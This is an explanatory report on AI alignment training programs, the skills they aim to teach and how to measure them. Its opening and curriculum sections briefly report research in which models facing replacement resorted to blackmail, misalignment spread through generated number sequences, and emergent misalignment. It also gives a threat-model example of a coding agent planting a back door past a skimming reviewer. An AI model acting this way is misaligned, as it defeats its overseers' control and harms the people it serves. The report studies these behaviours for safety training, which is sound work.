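# What Skills AI Alignment Training Programs Produce, and How to Measure Them

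## Alignment training programs and the skills in question

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend and keeping them under human control as they grow more capable. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026) estimates that more than 80 percent of full-time AI safety researchers run experiments, mostly on the kind of neural network behind today's language models, while the rest do mathematics.

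Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists typical experiments from its fellowship. In one, fellows placed 16 leading models in a simulated company where the models could send email and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict of goals, models from several developers took harmful actions, including blackmail. In another, fellows had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model developed the same preference, and misaligned behavior could spread the same way. Other researchers try to read a model's internal computations (interpretability) or look for ways to supervise systems whose work people can no longer easily check (scalable oversight). A smaller group works on the laws, standards and company policies around AI (governance).

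An alignment training program is any organized course, bootcamp or fellowship that prepares people for alignment work. Most organizers use the term "AI safety", which also covers security and misuse, and many train policy people as well as engineers.

### Kinds of program

Discussion courses are the smallest commitment. BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, runs free ones online. Participants alternate two or three hours of reading with two-hour discussions with about eight peers and a facilitator. A course takes 25 or 30 hours, spread over either about a week or five weeks, and those who finish get a shareable certificate. BlueDot says it has trained more than 5,000 people since 2022, but that count includes courses on governance and biosecurity, so fewer were preparing for technical alignment work.

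A university course requires more work, typically a term of lectures, reading and graded assignments as part of a degree. The *Roadmap* sorts programs into four levels, from BlueDot up to full-time fellowships, but includes no university courses.

Bootcamps are full-time and built on exercises. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, brings about 30 people to London for four to five weeks of programming, much of it in pairs, and ends with a week-long project. It expects participants to already know some mathematics and coding. ML4Good (2026) runs a more general eight-day residential camp, with one track for technical people and one for governance and strategy. About 20 people attend each camp, after 10 to 20 hours of preparation at home.

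People can fit part-time mentored projects around a job or a degree. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) matches applicants with mentors who have each proposed a project. Participants work remotely for 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. AI Safety Camp also runs online for three months, and its participants form teams around projects that the organizers have already selected. Neither program pays its participants.

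Full-time fellowships pay their participants and are close to a first research job. The best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), with offices in Berkeley and London. According to MATS (2026), most fellows in its summer program spend 12 weeks on their own project, which they scope with a mentor in the early weeks. They also meet with a research manager, a staff member who helps with stalled projects and comments on plans. Fellows write a research plan during the program and present a poster at the end. About three quarters then continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so the full fellowship often lasts nine months or more.

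The other fellowships differ in length and in how much choice they give fellows. Anthropic's lasts four months, and its mentors pitch project ideas that fellows choose from and shape. LASR Labs, in London, has teams of three or four fellows spend 13 weeks writing a paper together. Astra, a five-month program in Berkeley, gives each fellow weekly meetings with a senior expert and with a research manager, according to Constellation, the research center that runs it. Two shorter programs take governance projects as well as technical ones. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists ERA, in Cambridge, at ten weeks, and *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-week program in London with a cohort of about 25.

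### History and scale

The first AI Safety Camp met on the island of Gran Canaria in April 2018. Linsefors and a co-author, who helped organize it, reported that 32 people applied and that the organizers accepted 25, four of whom could not come. The other 21 split into five teams and worked for ten days on topics that participants had proposed. There were no teachers, because the organizers saw that few experts had time to train anyone and wanted newcomers to learn research by doing it together. The event cost €11,572.

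MATS followed in late 2021 and BlueDot in 2022. ARENA reached its ninth round in October 2026. AI developers started fellowships later. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and OpenAI scheduled a safety fellowship to start in September 2026. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year, offering fellows $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. It has since added a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 people a year who already have their own research agenda. AI Safety Camp held its eleventh edition in 2026.

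The total number of people in these programs is uncertain. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organizations have published about hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs in 2026, but gives no calculation. The figure is believable if it includes part-time programs. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* puts a cohort at about 120 fellows, or about 360 a year, and most other full-time fellowships are much smaller. SPAR, which is part-time, offered more than 130 projects in a single round.

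*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, citing research its author had not yet published. Figures from individual programs partly support this. Anthropic's fall 2025 cohort had 32 places for more than 2,000 applicants, an acceptance rate of at most 1.6 percent, and Pivotal accepts around 3 percent. MATS, which counted roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, accepts about 5 percent. The part-time programs are easier to enter. At SPAR, in fall 2025, 13 percent of those who applied to one or two projects found a place, as did 33 percent of those who applied to between six and ten. Similarly, someone who applies to five fellowships has a better chance of getting into one of them than any single program's rate suggests. Even so, admission is far more selective than in 2018, when the first camp accepted 25 of its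 32 applicants.

### The skills

Organizers and employers ask for roughly the same six skills. The most concrete is research engineering, which means building and running machine-learning experiments reliably and quickly. It includes writing working code and setting up the infrastructure for large runs. It is probably the easiest of the six to test, because an examiner can set a task and check whether the code does it.

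Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions, scope them and decide what to try next without constant guidance. A person with good taste drops a project that won't work in its second week rather than its tenth. LASR Labs warns that learning to tell which projects are promising often takes many years, and it gives its fellows their first week to start learning this.

Threat modeling, a term from computer security, means systematically working out what harm a system could cause or suffer, what steps would lead to it, and which defenses would stop it. For an AI agent that writes code inside a company, a threat model might start with a harm, such as the agent planting a back door in the product. It would then list what the agent would need, such as permission to change the code and a reviewer who skims, and identify which check would stop the agent. MATS has its fellows write a report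 by the middle of the program on their project's threat model and its theory of change, which explains how the research is supposed to reduce the risk.

Knowledge of the field means knowing which problems people have worked on, what they found and what remains open. It is not strictly a skill, but a researcher without it will repeat old work. Communication is the ability to explain an experiment's results and what follows from them. LASR Labs adds that the reasoning should be transparent, so that a reader can see where it might be wrong.

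The last skill is independence, the ability to complete a project with little supervision. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites interviews with hiring managers which suggest that organizations hire people who need little help because experienced researchers are too scarce to supervise many juniors. Independence overlaps with research taste, but some people choose good directions and stall whenever their mentor is away, while others keep working alone for months in a bad direction.

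### Skill, knowledge, credentials and contacts

A program can leave someone better off without making them more skilled. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) gives an unusually complete list of the possible benefits. GovAI, a research organization for AI governance, offers its fellows a deeper understanding of the subject, a network of experts, skills and a professional profile. More simply, these are knowledge, contacts, skill and a credential. Skill is being able to do something new, or to do something better than before. Knowledge is what one can recall and explain. A credential is anything that persuades a stranger to take an applicant seriously, such as a certificate, a line on a résumé or a published paper. Contacts are people who will answer an email or pass on a name.

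Skills and credentials are hard to separate in research output, because the same paper or code repository can show skill and serve as a credential. Organizers have recognized its use as a credential from the start. In *AI Safety Research Camp*, the plan for the 2018 camp, organizers expected participants to leave with code they could present "as evidence of engineering skill", and SPAR tells applicants that finished projects are a strong signal for future opportunities. But a good repository shows only that somebody on the team had the skill by the end of the program. A participant may have had it on the first day, or a teammate may have written the difficult part.

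Ines, an invented participant, wrote software for a bank for four years, completed a three-month fellowship, and six months later joined a team that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. She may have gained skill. In that case, her experiments took weeks in the spring and often measured the wrong thing, but by autumn she could run a sound one in two days, and she passed a work test that she would have failed before. Or her coding may have stayed the same, and knowledge may have helped her instead, because she had read the literature on evaluations and could tell the interviewer why a recent result might not hold up.

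The fellowship may also have given her no new knowledge or skills. The team may have had 400 applications and read closely only those that mentioned a fellowship it recognized, in which case the credential got her the job. Or her mentor may have heard about the opening and sent the team her name before the team advertised it. A fifth possibility is that the fellowship did nothing for her career. She may have already published a paper on testing language models that the team had noticed, and would have had the offer by autumn anyway.

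All five versions of Ines look the same in alumni statistics. MATS reports that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field, and any mixture of these stories could explain that figure. The difference matters to anyone who runs or funds a program. The field has a better researcher if Ines learned to do better experiments. But if the fellowship's name put her application ahead of others, the main result may be that she got the job instead of an equally able applicant. Contacts fall somewhere in between, since a mentor who knows both the person and the team can sometimes make a match that an open search would miss.

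### Selection effects and counterfactual effects

The fifth story, repeated across a whole cohort, is a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that comes from who was admitted and not from what the program did. A program that admits people for the skills it hopes to teach will graduate people with those skills even if it teaches them nothing. Fellowships with low acceptance rates are especially prone to this. The *Roadmap* estimates from anecdotal evidence that the typical person admitted to a full-time fellowship has one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference, or something equivalent. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS gave applicants to its empirical (experimental research) track standardized assessments of research taste and technical implementation.

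The problem dates back to the earliest programs. After the first AI Safety Camp, Linsefors and a co-author noted that many participants were already junior researchers or had made up their minds about the field before they came. At least two had changed their career plans toward AI safety. Counting everyone who later worked in the field would have attributed many more career changes to the camp.

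Evaluators want to know a program's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened to participants and what would have happened to them without the program. Nobody, including Ines, can observe what would have happened to her without it. She can guess, and many programs ask their alumni to guess, but MATS itself cautions that such answers are an alum's subjective view and not a controlled estimate. The effect on a group is easier to estimate because researchers can compare participants with similar people who did not attend.

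A fellowship may have both a strong selection effect and a real counterfactual effect, because it can choose excellent people and still make them better. It can also help people get a job sooner. If Ines would have found the same job on her own a year later, the fellowship gained her a year, which is worth something but much less than a career.

People who don't attend a given program usually get some other training. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a researcher with a PhD in alignment who had already completed both LASR Labs and MATS, so all three programs can list him as an alumnus. If one of them had rejected him, he would probably have spent those months at another. The effect of a single fellowship on someone like him is therefore the difference between that fellowship and the next best one.

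## Syllabuses, hiring interviews and job advertisements

Organizers publish syllabuses of what they plan to teach, and employers say in interviews and job advertisements whom they want to hire. Comparing these sources can show whether programs aim to teach the skills that employers need, but not whether participants acquire them.

### What participants practice

ARENA mostly teaches research engineering. Its eighth round ran in London in May and June 2026. The optional first week covered the basics of neural networks and of PyTorch, a software library for building them. Participants spent one day building GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch. In the second week they studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and worked through methods from well-known interpretability papers, including linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept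 in a model's internal activity. The third week covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error. Participants programmed standard learning algorithms and studied how developers use them to train language models on human preferences.

The fourth week covered evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. ARENA includes threat modeling in this week, which makes sense because a tester has to know what harm a model might cause before designing a test for it. Participants used a language model to generate test questions, and they also built agents. In the last week they did a capstone project between career talks and advising sessions. They had another chance to run a small project from start to finish at a hackathon.

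Teaching assistants are on hand throughout, and participants can summon one through the chat system. In the evaluations week, however, participants often felt that they got less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose baselines and think about statistical significance. I would expect this complaint wherever a course moves from code to judgment

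: a learning algorithm with a bug usually fails visibly, while an evaluation can run without error and still measure the wrong thing.

After its seventh round, ARENA added a chapter on alignment science, with five sets of exercises that take a day or two each. One set covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations.

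BlueDot Impact's courses are built on reading and discussion and involve much less practice. Its *Technical AI Safety* course covers training methods, evaluations, interpretability and ways to contain a model that may be unsafe. Participants do some threat modeling in a 50-minute exercise called "Break the kill chain". A kill chain is the sequence of steps an attacker has to complete, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. One participant's notes, also titled *Technical AI Safety*, mention a kill chain for gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of society through many small decisions to delegate to AI, each sensible on its own.

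Graduates can apply for a follow-up, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*, in which they produce a piece of work with limited help from an expert. According to BlueDot's job description, *Mentor*, the project has four sessions, and for each session BlueDot pays the mentor for about four hours of individual support and a one-hour group check-in.

BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a course on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), mainly teaches strategic judgment. Participants should finish with an opinion on which threats matter, early ideas about solutions, and concrete next steps. In an earlier version, participants mapped the possible threats, ranked them, and then worked through three layers of defense: preventing dangerous training, constraining dangerous capabilities, and withstanding dangerous actions. In the later version, they study loss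 of control, authoritarianism, and biological misuse, then write their own assessment of the situation and a plan, but neither version requires them to run an experiment.

University courses come closer to research. To get into Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate course that the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught that fall, students had to reproduce a version of the emergent misalignment result as homework. Barak set the task in his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) and offered to refund up to $40 of computing costs. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, 274 people filled out an interest form. Harvard (2025) listed 65 students in its evaluation of the course.

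Once admitted, students reproduced another published result at midterm and finished with a five-to-ten-page paper and a poster. A group of about four also gave a short presentation at most lectures. The teaching staff only lightly enforced the reading. Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that weekly homework was hard to fit into such a course, and he worried that students learn less when the lectures get too philosophical. For a final project in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), four students looked for the mechanism behind the owl result from Anthropic's fellowship.

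Other universities also build their courses around a project, but they grade different parts of it. Students in Princeton's *COS 598A* write a three- or four-page proposal before doing most of the work. They must explain why the problem matters, state a hypothesis, name the data and metrics, report any pilot results, and describe the choices and obstacles ahead. Of all the published assignments, this one comes closest to giving students direct practice in research taste, because an instructor can object to a bad question before the student has spent a month on it.

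UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) has hands-on homework, an in-class quiz and project presentations. In UMass' *CS 690*, a course on trustworthy AI, half the grade comes from a group research project and another 40 percent from two assignments that combine slides, a report and code. Stanford's CS 120 (fall 2025) ends with two optional sessions where students can work on final projects and get feedback. Student groups ask for far less work. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group at MIT, covers threat models and assigns no work outside its weekly meetings.

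A fellow's project has no answer key and lasts much longer. A sound version of the owl experiment, for example, needs number sequences with no hidden mention of owls, a second model trained on them, and a comparison model trained on numbers from an ordinary source. Setting that up is research engineering. Once the effect appears, the fellow has to decide whether to test other preferences, try other pairs of models or look for the mechanism, and only some of those choices will produce useful results. A mentor and, at MATS, a research manager comment during the project.

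The table compares five programs. "Practiced" means participants do the activity and someone comments on or grades their work, and "absent" means the published outline doesn't include the activity.

| Skill | ARENA | BlueDot Impact, technical course | BlueDot Impact, strategy course | Harvard | MATS fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineering | Practiced | Read about | Absent | Practiced | Practiced |
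| Research taste | Practiced (about a week) | Read about | Read about | Practiced | Practiced |
| Threat modeling | Practiced (feedback often thin) | Practiced (about an hour) | Practiced | Read about | Practiced |
| Knowledge of the field | Practiced | Practiced | Practiced | Practiced | Practiced |
| Communication | Absent | Practiced | Practiced | Practiced | Practiced |
| Independence | Practiced (about a week) | Absent | Absent | Practiced | Practiced |

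The MATS column looks better than it should. Fellows can practice every skill, but how much they practice each one depends on their project and mentor. If the mentor supplies the research question and the experimental plan, the fellow may get very little practice at choosing either.

### What employers ask for

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts, for 30 minutes to two hours each. They sorted the researchers employers described into three types. Connectors think up new research directions and link theory to experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide on the next. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

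Most employers wanted Iterators. Safety teams at large AI developers wanted them because they had more experiments planned than people to run them. Organizations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators, usually because a founder had already set the direction. Those with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers, because they needed people to manage their Iterators. Several interviewees described their ideal hires as roughly 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors.

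MATS found low demand for Connectors partly because it asked existing organizations, which already have an agenda and seldom want a second one. The field might badly need new agendas even if no current employer has a vacancy for someone to write them. MATS also had too little material from governance organizations to analyze, and its interviewees disagreed about what the field would need later.

John Teichman of MATS Research repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Employers still preferred Iterators, but they put more weight on independence because they had too few senior people to supervise juniors. Teichman calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Employers also wanted people who could find their way around a large production codebase and, for governance jobs, people who had worked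 in government.

MATS chose the organizations according to its own view of the field, and Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. He interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work. MATS also has a stake in his conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. But he also reported a finding unfavorable to MATS, that employers often consider a three-month fellowship too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

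Two other groups asked employers similar questions. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers most wanted people who could own and lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. Years of experience outside the field counted, and so did a few impressive projects. But BlueDot doesn't say how many managers made each point, its example profiles are composites, and the piece ends by recommending BlueDot's own course as a strong signal of motivation. I'd put little weight on that last part

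, since the seller is describing the product.

The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organizations and summarized their answers for job hunters in *Survey results*. The hardest people to find were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Asked how to build skills, respondents mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by Talos (a policy fellowship), MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. Several thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a capable person enough AI background to be hired, except in technical research. They also urged applicants to publish their work so employers can see they are able to do it.

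Much of the difference is probably because the respondents led whole organizations and have to fill policy and operations jobs as well as research ones. The summary also gives no counts, so a program that three people recommended would look the same as one that 20 did.

Job advertisements cover far more employers. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organizations, each tagged with the main skills it required. Research was tagged on 43 percent of postings, policy on 24 percent, software engineering on 21 percent and information security on 19 percent. At six large AI developers, which posted 645 of the jobs, information security was tagged on 49 percent, software engineering on 39 percent and research on 37 percent. Of 349 leadership jobs, 52 percent had the management tag and 9 percent had the research tag.

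These numbers measure how often employers advertise, not how badly they need someone. One posting may cover five vacancies, and an employer may post the same vacancy twice. Organizations fill many jobs, especially senior ones, without advertising. The board's staff decide which jobs to include, and they tag only the most important skills. They have no tag for research taste or independence, the two qualities that employers stressed most in interviews, so the absence of these qualities from the numbers doesn't show that employers don't want them.

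### References and credentials

According to interviews by MATS Research, the strongest signal in hiring is having worked with the applicant, or hearing from a trusted colleague who has. This counts for more than credentials, job interviews or even publications. The shortage of supervisors explains much of this. An organization without spare senior staff can't provide a lot of help to a promising person who turns out to need it two months into the job, so it has to know before hiring how much help they will need.

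A fellowship credential is a poor guide to a fellow's skill, because the best fellow and the median one can put the same line on a résumé. Papers have several authors, which makes it hard to tell what the fellow contributed, and an interviewer sees an applicant for only an hour or two. A mentor has watched the fellow work for months and knows what they did when an experiment failed.

Employers also need to know how much weight to give a mentor's praise. Interviewees dismissed ordinary academic letters because "every professor says their students are brilliant". If a researcher has supervised 20 fellows and says that one was among the best two, an employer who has hired some of the others knows roughly what to expect. Some employers suggested that mentors give all fellows a structured evaluation of their research taste, speed, communication and independence when they leave.

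Such a reference gives the employer the benefit of months of observation, whether or not the fellow learned anything. MATS has been fairly open about its reliance on selection. Its staff wrote in 2024 that most people need years to develop the skills to contribute, while the research phase then lasted 10 weeks, so the program's success depended heavily on finding the right people. They considered it more reliable to pick applicants who were already 90 percent of the way there than to train even a very fast learner from scratch.

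Some employers in the later interviews would go further and replace the three-month project with a four-week work trial. They estimated that this would let them screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. The trial would serve only to select candidates. It is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that three months is too short to recognize independence, unless the employer mainly wants to know whether someone can work in its own setting.

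### The expected effect of AI on junior jobs

In interviews Teichman held in late 2025, some teams at leading AI companies said that within three years AI had completely changed how they worked. They were moving toward agents that build whole features on their own. Employers had seen these tools help senior engineers more than beginners. Senior engineers noticed when an agent's code was badly designed and told the agent what to fix, while junior engineers often accepted the code as it was, and someone later had to rewrite it.

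The same argument applies to research. Suppose an experiment used to take an afternoon to think up and a week to program. If an agent can program it in an hour, a researcher can run many more experiments, and most of the human work is choosing them and noticing when a result is wrong. A junior researcher hired to program has much less to do, and one who chooses experiments badly wastes more computing time than before. So the organizations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste, strategic judgment and the ability to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organizations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

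The people who made these forecasts were still hiring Iterators at the time. MATS Research had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, though Teichman's impression was that the three types remained useful while the emphasis was shifting. The forecasts also leave a training problem unsolved, because senior engineers learned to recognize bad code by writing and repairing a lot of it. If employers stop paying juniors to do that, future seniors will have to get the experience elsewhere, most obviously in bootcamps and fellowships.

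### Where training and demand differ

The clearest mismatch is in the kind of programming. ARENA's participants write small, self-contained programs, while employers want people who can work in a large codebase that many others are changing. Some of that work is hard to teach outside the companies. For example, changing a production model to refuse more harmful requests can make it worse at following instructions or writing code, and MATS Research reports that AI companies mostly fill such jobs with engineers they already employ. For other jobs, interviewees proposed giving fellows a shared computing cluster and a large codebase, and requiring them to submit changes for review as employees do.

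Ways of working with coding agents were among the topics that participants in ARENA's eighth round most often asked it to add. The existing exercises are still useful, because someone who has built a learning algorithm by hand is more likely to see what is wrong with an agent's version, which employers say juniors fail to do. A course could also practice this skill directly by giving participants an agent's code with a subtle error to find, but none of the published outlines includes such an exercise.

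Programs spend little time on research taste relative to its importance. ARENA leaves it to the capstone week and a hackathon, and BlueDot's participants choose their own focus but don't do the research that would show whether they chose well. Princeton's graded proposal takes comparatively little effort and would fit into almost any program, but it only gives practice in the first choice of a project. To practice deciding whether to continue a project after six weeks, participants need to have worked on one for that long, so bootcamps probably can't teach this part of research taste however they arrange their schedules.

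Other gaps are in skills that technical programs hardly try to teach. Nearly half the postings at the large AI developers asked for information security, and the leadership postings mostly asked for management. Neither is a subject in the technical outlines, although threat modeling overlaps with security. Governance employers told Teichman that many technically strong candidates don't know which government agencies exist or how a policy gets made. They thought candidates could learn only part of this from reading, and recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks.

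This doesn't mean every program should teach all of these things. People can learn management in other industries, and employers that 80,000 Hours surveyed recommended startups for operations and engineering experience. Someone who has managed engineers for ten years might need exactly what 25 hours of discussion about AI risk provides. Reading courses are hardest to justify for a recent graduate who takes one after another, because they keep adding knowledge of the field when employers are mostly short of other skills.

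### Execution and strategic judgment

People disagree about whether the fellowships' participants are getting better. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field should train more people and start more organizations. In the discussion that followed, he said MATS had raised its bar with every program for four years. This astonished one critic, who thought that the quality of the median participant had obviously gone down over the last few cohorts, and that half of the participants couldn't really explain by the end of the program why AI might threaten human survival. The critic thought they might be better machine-learning researchers than the early participants but contributed less to the field.

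Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and that the share of would-be mentors it accepted had fallen from 100 to 27 percent. He added that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had consistently gone up, and that the claim about half the participants was wrong.

The critic was right not to accept the falling acceptance rate as evidence that quality was rising. The critic worried that as a program becomes prestigious, more people apply who have learned to look like what it selects for, and the acceptance rate would fall in that case too. The critic similarly suspected that mentor ratings had gone up because MATS had taken on more mentors who wanted machine-learning skill and then supplied them with people who had it.

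Kidd largely agreed on this point. He wrote that more and more MATS mentors care mainly about research execution and not about knowledge of AI safety strategy, which he regards as good. According to Kidd, most of the technical mentors whom the critic respected had the same priorities and believed that people can learn strategy and research taste on the job. MATS had also offered strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but few fellows took part.

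In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts guessed that quality had gone down slightly, with fewer people who stood out, but also remembered more very incompetent people in the fourth. Most members of the eighth cohort were very concerned about whether AI threatens human survival, though some seemed never to have thought about it. Another commenter suggested a harmless explanation, which was that people who had cared about the subject for years applied to the first cohorts, so later and larger ones were bound to contain fewer of them.

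One commenter accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in favor of mentors who worked on easier, less useful ones. Kidd answered that this referred to two people, that the decision had been hard, and that a committee including experts in their field had advised on it. The commenter apologized for the tone but still objected to MATS deferring to a committee about which research matters. Another participant, who mentors at MATS, pointed to the fellows' incentives. A fellow who thinks hard for three months and ends up with a better understanding has little to show an employer, while one who completes a modest experiment has a poster and perhaps a paper.

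The two sides partly mean different things by judgment. Research taste, or knowing which experiment to try next, improves with feedback, and each experiment provides some. That supports Kidd's view that people can learn it on the job. Strategic judgment is about which problems matter for reducing the risk from AI, and a researcher can run a successful experiment without learning anything about that. The critic accepted that people often learn judgment at work, but doubted that those who didn't already care about the risk would do so, and didn't trust every good researcher to know what the field most needs.

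Learning on the job also requires someone to learn from, and the employers in the MATS interviews lacked supervisors. If fellowships leave employers to teach judgment, while employers hire only people who already have it, many fellows will have nowhere to learn it. Kidd expects the emphasis to change as AI takes over more of the Iterators' work, and thinks mentors may again value strategic knowledge.

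## What participants say they learned

The easiest way to find out what people learned is to ask them, and ARENA does this every round. In its seventh round, in January and February 2026, all 29 participants filled out one survey before the first day and another on the last day, rating the same skills each time from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). Their average ratings rose from 3.7 to 7.0 for interpretability, from 4.0 to 7.0 for reinforcement learning and from 4.5 to 7.9 for evaluations.

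### ARENA's surveys

The surveys also cover narrower tasks, such as identifying a circuit (the part of a network that does a particular job) and working with DQN and PPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows average ratings before and after the sixth round (fall 2025, 27 participants), the seventh, and the eighth (May and June 2026, 26 participants).

| Self-rating | Sixth round | Seventh round | Eighth round |
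|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 6.8 to 8.0 | 6.2 to 8.7 | 5.7 to 8.0 |
| PyTorch | 5.1 to 7.1 | 4.9 to 7.4 | 4.3 to 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Identifying a circuit | 4.2 to 7.9 | 4.2 to 8.7 | 4.3 to 7.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Understanding its main concepts | 5.6 to 8.5 | 6.2 to 9.1 | 4.0 to 8.1 |
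| Building a DQN agent | 4.2 to 7.6 | 6.1 to 9.3 | 3.3 to 7.9 |
| Building a PPO agent | Not reported | 5.5 to 9.0 | 2.9 to 7.6 |
| Evaluations | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Designing an evaluation | 5.2 to 8.7 | 6.4 to 9.3 | 5.0 to 8.1 |

Every rating rose in every round, by between 1.2 and 4.7 points. Participants finished with higher ratings on single tasks than on whole subjects. After the seventh round, they rated themselves 9.3 at building a DQN agent but 7.0 at reinforcement learning. This gap is reasonable, because they had just studied DQN, while becoming an expert in reinforcement learning takes years.

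ARENA called the seventh round's results the best since its current staff took over. Gains in all three main subjects were 0.4 to 0.9 points larger than in the sixth round. But the gain for designing an evaluation was smaller, as was the gain for building a DQN agent, which fell from 3.4 points to 3.2. Participants in the seventh round had started higher on both tasks and had less room to improve on a scale that stops at 10.

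The differences between rounds are also small for groups of this size. ARENA doesn't publish how widely individual gains varied. If they had a standard deviation of two points, the average gain for 29 people would have a standard error of almost 0.4, and the difference between two such rounds would have a standard error of about 0.5. For the sixth round, ARENA also gives two different starting averages for interpretability (3.7 and 3.4) and for evaluations (4.2 and 3.9). The lower numbers match those ARENA reported for its fifth round, so someone may have copied them by mistake.

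ARENA also asks participants how long they would have needed to learn the material alone. In the seventh round, they estimated 1.6 weeks for the basics, 3.2 for interpretability, 3.0 for reinforcement learning and 1.6 for evaluations, for a total of 9.4 weeks. ARENA teaches this material in four weeks. The total was 10.8 weeks in the sixth round and 9.6 in the eighth.

These estimates are guesses about something the participants never did, and they assume that the participants would have finished. One person in the eighth round wrote that ARENA's main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than speed. The estimates understate what the program contributed for anyone who would have given up.

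The estimates also show that a large gain in ratings doesn't have to mean a large effect. Of the three main subjects, evaluations had the biggest rise in ratings and the shortest self-study estimate in every round from the fifth to the eighth. In the eighth, ratings for evaluations rose by 3.6 points, but participants thought they could have learned the material alone in 1.3 weeks. ARENA concluded that they could have learned much of it independently.

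### MATS participants and the summer they might have had

ARENA's before-and-after ratings have no comparison group. MATS tried to make up for the lack of one in its own survey by asking participants to compare the program with the summer they would otherwise have had. In its summer 2023 program, 60 people did research for about eight weeks. At the end, participants rated how much they had strengthened their technical skills, from 1 (no improvement compared with the alternative summer) to 10 (significant improvement). The average was 7.2 (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023).

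Two other questions covered parts of research taste, but on these a 1 meant no change during the program. Participants rated their improvement at an average of 6.9 for adjusting their research direction independently and 5.9 for developing a theory of change. These ratings don't measure how much they would have improved elsewhere.

Even for technical skill, participants were not all comparing MATS with the same thing. When asked what they might have done instead, 41 percent said a job at a tech company, 46 percent independent study and 50 percent independent research (they could choose more than one). A summer of full-time programming is a much tougher comparison than a summer of reading at home. Participants also couldn't use the scale to say that the alternative would have taught them more. Anyone who believed that could only answer 1, which pushes the average up.

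Participants rated their breadth of knowledge at the start and end of the program by estimating how well they understood the research agendas of the major alignment organizations. A 10 meant they could talk to researchers at any of these organizations and pass for someone who believed in its agenda. The average rose by 1.75 points, but two people's ratings fell by a point. Rocket and colleagues suggested that these two had either answered inconsistently or discovered that they had known less than they thought.

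People answer inconsistently, even about things they can count. At the start of the program, one participant reported that they would feel comfortable asking 30 professionals in the field for advice. At the end, they reported 20. It's unlikely that they lost ten contacts in eight weeks.

### Response shift

People who learn a subject also learn how much there is to know, and they may then judge themselves by a stricter standard. Psychologists call this response shift. According to *Just Research*, an evaluation of a course for medical researchers, participants may for this reason overrate their skills before training and underrate them afterward. Some of ARENA's sixth-round participants noticed this in themselves and said their ratings might not capture how much they had improved.

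Suppose two participants, Lena and Tom, each score 20 out of 100 on a test of research engineering before a program and 60 after it. Lena knows from the start that experts score 100, so she rates herself 2 out of 10 before the program and 6 after it. Tom thinks experts score 50, so he rates himself 4 at first. During the program he sees what experts can do, and at the end he also rates himself 6. Both improved by 40 points, but Lena reports a gain of four and Tom a gain of two. If the program had taught Tom nothing except how good experts are, his rating would have dropped from 4 to 2.

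The error can also go the other way. A physicist who scores 20 but assumes that everyone in AI safety knows far more might choose a self-rating of 1 at the start and 6 at the end, reporting a gain of five for the same progress.

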